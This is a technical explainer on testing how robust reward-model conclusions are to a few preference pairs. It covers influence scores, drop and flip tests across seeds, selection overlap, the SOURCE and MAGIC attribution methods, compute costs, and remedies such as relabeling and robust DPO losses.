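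The choice of Hessian approximation mattered in these tests. K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, did best on grammar, while plain gradients were the weakest throughout. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) also found that K-FAC had a lower approximation error than plain gradients. In some fine-tuning experiments, however, K-FAC and plain gradients performed equally well, so the benefit of a better Hessian seems to depend on the setting.

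In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, influence scores found relevant training data more often than Li and colleagues' results would suggest. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed and didn't retrain without the ten highest-scoring sentences. They also divided each gradient by its length to stop a few very large gradients from dominating. This can improve a ranking, but the resulting score, which lies between −1 and 1, no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

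### Which uses survive which errors

Whether an error matters depends on what the analyst wants from the scores.

| Source of error | What becomes unreliable | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Linearization | The size of the predicted change | Choosing which pairs to drop in a refit |
| Group effects | The sum of the scores | Comparing groups, if the model has one optimum and a penalty |
| Damping and approximate Hessians | The size, and sometimes the order | Finding suspicious labels |
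| Unfinished training | Predictions about a model trained for longer | Debugging the current model |
| Random start and data order | Predictions about any single retrained model | Estimating an average over several runs |

In the example with 100 comparisons, the score for B's only win is finite, although the true effect is infinite. That score is still about 100 times the size of any other, so sorting by score finds the right comparison, and a refit then shows a large effect.

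Comparing groups could help with preference data because the pairs come from different annotators. Koh and colleagues ranked the crowdworkers who wrote examples for a language dataset and found that a worker's influence was unrelated to the number of examples they contributed. They used a linear model, so the closest equivalent is a reward model with a penalized linear head on a frozen language model.

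The earlier detection and pruning experiments suggest that damping and Hessian approximations are less of a problem for finding bad labels than for finding helpful pairs. A drop test often needs those helpful pairs, so an analyst should try more than one ranking.

Unfinished training matters little if the aim is to correct a particular mistake. Schioppa and colleagues fixed wrong predictions with a few extra training steps on influential examples. Those steps start from the current weights, where the influence scores are most accurate.

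*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes training several models with different seeds and averaging each example's score across them, which reduces the effect of random choices on the scores. The average better predicts what usually happens when a pair is missing, but a team that trains only one reward model may still see a different result.

Refitting without the dropped pairs is a conclusive test for a regression, but random choices in training make it weaker for a reward model. When a retrained reward model gives a different result, the cause may be the missing pairs, the new starting weights or a different order of the data. Even with the seed fixed, dropping pairs can change which examples appear together in each training step. A reversal is therefore evidence about the pairs only if φ moved by more than it usually does between training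 runs on the same data.

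## How can the stability of a selection be tested in practice?

To find out how much φ usually moves between training runs, an analyst has to train several reward models on the unaltered data. A drop or flip test then has five steps:

1. Write down φ, the removal budget, the training settings, the number of random seeds and the rule for calling the conclusion overturned.
2. Train on the full selection with each seed and record φ.
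3. Score the pairs and propose a set within the budget.
4. Retrain with each seed, leaving out the proposed set or flipping its labels.
5. Retrain again after dropping or flipping random sets of the same size.

The plan in step 1 prevents the analyst from trying variations until one produces a reversal. Five versions of φ, three budgets and a choice between drops and flips make 30 possible tests. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%.

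In step 3, the analyst can average each pair's score over the models from step 2. A second scoring method is also worth trying, since influence scores and gradient similarity can identify different pairs as helpful. Each extra set needs its own retraining runs, so the analyst should also specify in the plan how many sets to try.

For step 4, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) sets the weight of each removed example to zero and keeps everything else about training fixed. The remaining examples stay in the same batches, so a reshuffled data order can't cause a change in the result. Deleting the pairs from the file is closer to what a team would do in practice, but it adds noise by changing the batches.

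### Telling an effect from seed noise

Suppose the conclusion is that a reward model trained on 15,000 selected pairs orders at least 70% of held-out pairs correctly, and the budget is 150 pairs. The table shows invented accuracies for five seeds. The last column uses a new random set for each seed.

| Seed | All pairs | Without 150 chosen pairs | Without 150 random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2% | 70.1% | 71.0% |
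| 2 | 70.3% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 71.5% | 69.9% | 71.3% |
| 4 | 70.4% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 71.1% | 69.9% | 71.2% |
| Average | 70.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% |
| Standard deviation | 0.52 points | 0.52 points | 0.57 points |

An analyst who ran only seed 1 would have called the conclusion stable, because accuracy stayed above 70% without the chosen pairs, while one who ran only seed 4 would have thought that removing random pairs was enough to overturn it.

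On average, accuracy is 1.2 points lower without the chosen pairs than without the random ones. The standard error of that difference is √(0.52²/5 + 0.57²/5), or about 0.35 points. The difference is therefore about 3.5 standard errors. With so few runs, a difference must exceed about 2.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, so the choice of pairs had a real effect.

It is less certain whether the conclusion fails. The average of 69.6% is 1.7 standard errors below 70%, and with five runs a single average would have to be about 2.8 below for the difference to be significant. Ten seeds with the same average and spread would be enough to settle this. More seeds would not reduce the sampling error of the held-out set, which is about 0.46 points with 10,000 pairs. That error matters if the conclusion is also meant to cover new pairs.

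If σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the difference to detect, each group needs roughly 16(σ/δ)² runs for an 80% chance of finding it. With σ at 0.5 points, a difference of one point takes about four runs, half a point takes 16, and a tenth of a point takes 400. (For very small groups, the true number is slightly higher.)

The effect of a single pair is hard to measure by retraining. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They argue that one retrained model is a single draw from a wide distribution, so a low correlation between predicted and actual effects doesn't show that the predictions are wrong.

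They also point out that removing data can change the spread of results without changing the average much. In an artificial regression with one input, dropping one particular point shifted the average prediction more than dropping any other. Dropping a different point barely shifted the average but made the predictions vary much more between runs.

The same could happen to a conclusion about a reward model. If φ averages 0.9 points with a standard deviation of 0.5, the conclusion fails in about 4% of runs, assuming a normal distribution. If a removal doubles the standard deviation and leaves the average unchanged, the conclusion fails in about 18% of runs. A team that will train only one reward model should therefore record both the average φ and how often the conclusion fails.

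### Does the selection repeat?

Drop and flip tests use a fixed selection of pairs. To measure how repeatable that selection is, the analyst runs the selection procedure again with one change, such as a different seed, and counts the pairs that appear in both selections.

Some overlap happens by chance. If two independent random selections each take a share q of the data, on average q² of the data is in both and 2q − q² is in at least one, so the expected Jaccard similarity is about q/(2 − q).

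| Share selected | Share of each selection also in the other | Jaccard similarity by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.053 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |

A rule that keeps 90% of the pairs would reach 0.82 even if it chose them at random, so comparing the 10% that each run removed is more informative.

Suppose two runs each select 1,500 of 15,000 pairs and have 600 in common, for a Jaccard similarity of 0.25. Random selections would have about 150 in common, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the agreement is far above chance. But 60% of each selection is missing from the other. One way to adjust for chance is (600 − 150)/(1,500 − 150), or 0.33, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical selections.

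Low overlap between selections made with different seeds shows that the scores are noisy, while low overlap between scoring methods means that at least one method ranks the pairs badly. In either case, the analyst should train a reward model on each selection and compare φ, because different selections can lead to the same conclusion.

### The validation set decides which pairs are harmful

Selections made with two validation sets may overlap little because the sets reflect different preferences. An influence score is a dot product with the gradient of the validation loss, so for a given trained model, a pair's score on a mixed validation set is the weighted average of its scores on the parts.

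For example, take a training pair in which the longer response won. Suppose its score is +3 on validation pairs that favor short responses, where a positive score means harmful, and −2 on pairs that favor long ones. If a share a of the validation set favors short responses, the pair's score is

3a − 2(1 − a) = 5a − 2

The pair counts as harmful if a is above 40% and as helpful if it is below. A developer who prunes harmful pairs could therefore delete or keep this one depending on the makeup of the validation set. Averaging over a mixed set can also hide a bias. When Min and colleagues looked for length bias, validation pairs with short winning responses worked better than their full validation set.

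Small validation sets also make the scores noisy. If a training pair's influence on individual validation pairs has a standard deviation of 3 and averages 0.2 over 100 of them, the standard error is 0.3, so even the sign of the average is uncertain. The analyst can resample the validation pairs with replacement, repeat the selection and see which training pairs enter or leave it.

Using the same held-out pairs to choose the set and to measure φ is fine if the conclusion is only about those pairs. If the conclusion is about new prompts, this exaggerates the fragility, because the choice of set partly reflects peculiarities of the held-out pairs. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* avoided this by using separate pairs for the two purposes.

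### Scores that follow the training run

Some scoring methods need fewer of the assumptions that fail for neural networks. Datamodels, an older approach, trains many models on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear regression that predicts an outcome based on which examples were in the subset. It doesn't require a Hessian or a unique optimum, but it takes a very large number of training runs. TRAK, from 2023, replaces most of that retraining with gradients, which it compresses by random projection and averages over several models.

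Another approach, unrolled differentiation, treats training as a long chain of updates and differentiates through all of them. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes, this doesn't require training to have converged. If Δ is the change in the parameters caused by dropping a pair, each step of plain gradient descent on the full dataset updates it as

Δ ← (I − ηH)Δ + ηg/N

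where η is the learning rate, and g and H are the pair's gradient and the average Hessian at that step. The first term carries earlier changes forward, and the second adds the effect of the pair's absence from the current step.

With one parameter, constant curvature c and a constant gradient of 1, T steps at learning rate η give a total change of (1/N) × (1 − (1 − ηc)^T)/c. The influence formula gives (1/N) × 1/c, which is the limit as T grows. The table compares the two for T = 22 and η = 0.1, without the factor 1/N.

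| Curvature | Influence formula | Differentiating through 22 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 2.18 |

The two nearly agree in the steep direction, but in the flat direction the influence formula's estimate is about 46 times too large, because training stopped long before the parameter could move that far.

**SOURCE.** Exact unrolling needs the model's state at every step, which takes too much memory for a large model. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide the run into segments and treat the gradients and the Hessian as constant on average within each. For one segment with K steps, their method, SOURCE, replaces 1/c with

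(1 − e^(−ηKc))/c

For the example in the table, this gives 0.89 and 2.18. It behaves much like the influence formula with damping of 1/(ηK), here about 0.45. The learning rate and the length of training therefore determine the damping, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it.

The team used six saved checkpoints, so SOURCE took six times as much compute as ordinary influence scores with the same Hessian approximation. They tested it on models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. In a test similar to a drop test, they removed the examples that most supported a correct prediction, retrained with several seeds and checked whether the prediction was now wrong on average. SOURCE was better than earlier methods at finding examples whose removal had this effect.

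*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly for a single training run with a fixed seed. The algorithm starts from the gradient of φ at the final model and works backwards. At each step, it calculates how the weight of each example in that batch affected φ through the update, then passes the gradient back to the previous step. An example's influence score is the sum of its contributions.

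To save memory, the algorithm keeps only some checkpoints and repeats the training steps between them to recover intermediate models as needed. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC this way to choose training data for robots. For one target, such as the loss on one test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

Chen and colleagues point out that one backward pass can also handle any weighted sum of losses, such as the average validation loss. This suits a drop test, which usually has a single φ. For hundreds of separate targets, they developed approximations that need less computation but are much less accurate. With 50 passes for 500 test images, the best one reached a correlation of 0.34 when 1% of the data was removed.

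The table shows the rank correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the actual changes in loss after random removals.

| Model and data | 1% removed | 5% removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 0.96 | – | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| ResNet-9, small photographs | 0.91 | 0.78 | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemma-2B with LoRA, instructions | 0.97 | – | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Language model with 92 million parameters, short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 | Chen and colleagues |

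The better of TRAK and EK-FAC scored only about 0.25 on the photographs with 1% removed, and neither did better than chance on Gemma-2B. Their predicted changes also had the wrong order of magnitude, while MAGIC's were close to the actual changes.

These results are not enough to support a drop test, because it removes chosen examples rather than random ones. If 15,000 influence scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the total for 150 random pairs typically varies by about 12s, while the 150 highest scores add up to about 400s. Removing a random 20% of the data typically shifts the predicted result by only 49s, and MAGIC was already less accurate at that share. Its predictions for chosen sets could therefore be much worse, so the analyst still has to retrain.

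The method also needs a training process that responds smoothly to small changes in the weights. Standard training often doesn't, and adjusting it can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first was enough, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying algorithm, applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters to select training data and to poison it to reduce accuracy.

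None of the experiments with SOURCE or MAGIC described here used preference pairs. In principle, MAGIC should work for a reward model, since the preference loss is smooth and the Gemma-2B test already used LoRA. To estimate the effect of flipping a pair, one could add a reversed copy with a weight of zero, then take the derivative with respect to the copy's weight minus the derivative with respect to the original's.

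MAGIC's scores apply to one seed, so predicting the average effect across seeds takes several runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also use several runs, but they predict the whole distribution of outputs by shifting each model's output by the change predicted for that model. They tested this on small problems, including ones involving concrete strength and handwritten digits.

### What the tests cost

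Min and colleagues, for example, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with LoRA for four epochs on 15,000 pairs. At their speed of 11.1 hours per 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients takes about 1.7 hours. If one epoch of training takes about as long as one pass to compute gradients, a full training run takes about 6.7 hours. The other figures in the table are based on these estimates and are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

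| Method | Estimated time on one GPU |
|---|---|
| Frozen features, including 25 refits of a small head | about 1 hour |
| One influence pass | 1.7 hours |
| SOURCE with six checkpoints | 10 hours |
| MAGIC, one φ and one seed | 20–33 hours |
| Drop test: three conditions, five seeds | 100 hours |
| Drop and flip tests: five conditions, five seeds | 7 days |
| Retraining on 100 random subsets, one seed | 4 weeks |

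Retraining costs far more than the influence pass, so a cheaper scoring method saves little overall. A better method could be worth the extra money, because a badly chosen set wastes the five retraining runs that test it.

It makes sense to start with frozen features, where greedy removal and many seeds are computationally feasible. If removing a set of pairs reverses the conclusion, the analyst can then test the same removal on the full model. The full test is still necessary if the conclusion holds, because training the language model can change the features.

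### What to do about a fragile result

If a few pairs decide the result, the analyst should read them before changing anything. They may be labeling errors, near-ties, or correct examples of something rare in the data.

**Collecting more labels** is the natural response when the pairs are correct but rare. In the earlier invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, flipping three of the ten accuracy pairs reversed a preference. With 100 accuracy pairs and the same 70% win rate, a reversal would take 21 flips. The dataset would grow by only 9%, but the share of labels needed for a reversal would rise from 0.3% to 1.9%.

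Relabeling can correct mistakes, but checking only the influential pairs can bias the result. Suppose 100 labels are wrong, with 50 favoring the conclusion and 50 counting against it. If the analyst checks only pairs that count against the conclusion, every correction will favor it. Annotators should therefore check influential pairs from both ends of the ranking, mixed with random ones, without knowing which are which.

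**Deleting the pairs** is riskier. Of the 100 pairs flagged in Min and colleagues' length-bias check, people agreed with the labels on 38, so deleting all 100 would have removed valid information. Deletion can also leave the new conclusion more fragile than the old one. In the earlier contest that A won by 510 votes to 490, deleting 21 of A's wins puts B ahead by 490 to 489, and deleting two of B's wins then puts A back in front.

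One option is to train with a **robust loss**, which allows for wrong labels. Xu and colleagues compare several such losses for DPO. The same formulas apply to a reward model if p is the probability it gives to the recorded label and ε is the assumed chance that this label is wrong. The table shows how strongly a pair pulls the score gap towards its label when ε is 0.1. The last column shows the total change from flipping a pair with p = 0.99, which is the sum of its pulls before and after the flip.

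| Loss | Pull | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | Total change from a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 − p | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| cDPO | 1 − p − ε | 0.40 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| rDPO | 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.63 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| FA-DPO | (1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε) | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

A loss designed for noisy labels doesn't necessarily make a conclusion less sensitive to individual pairs. rDPO corrects for the average effect of random flips, but it increases the effect of each flip at the same scores. FA-DPO, the loss that Xu and colleagues propose, gives almost no weight to a pair that strongly contradicts the model. If ε is above 0.5, FA-DPO reverses the pair's effect on the model.

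A bad estimate of a pair's ε could make FA-DPO ignore a correct label on a rare subject. The Huber loss has a similar drawback because it can change what the fit measures. FA-DPO's loss also curves downward for pairs with low p, which can create several optima and make influence scores harder to compute.

**Reporting uncertainty.** If the result stays fragile, the team can publish the test along with the conclusion. In the example with five seeds, it could report that accuracy averaged 70.9% and ranged from 70.3% to 71.5%. It could add that accuracy was 69.6% after removing 150 selected pairs and 70.8% after removing 150 random pairs. If the team is comparing two reward models and their order changes from seed to seed, it should call them tied.
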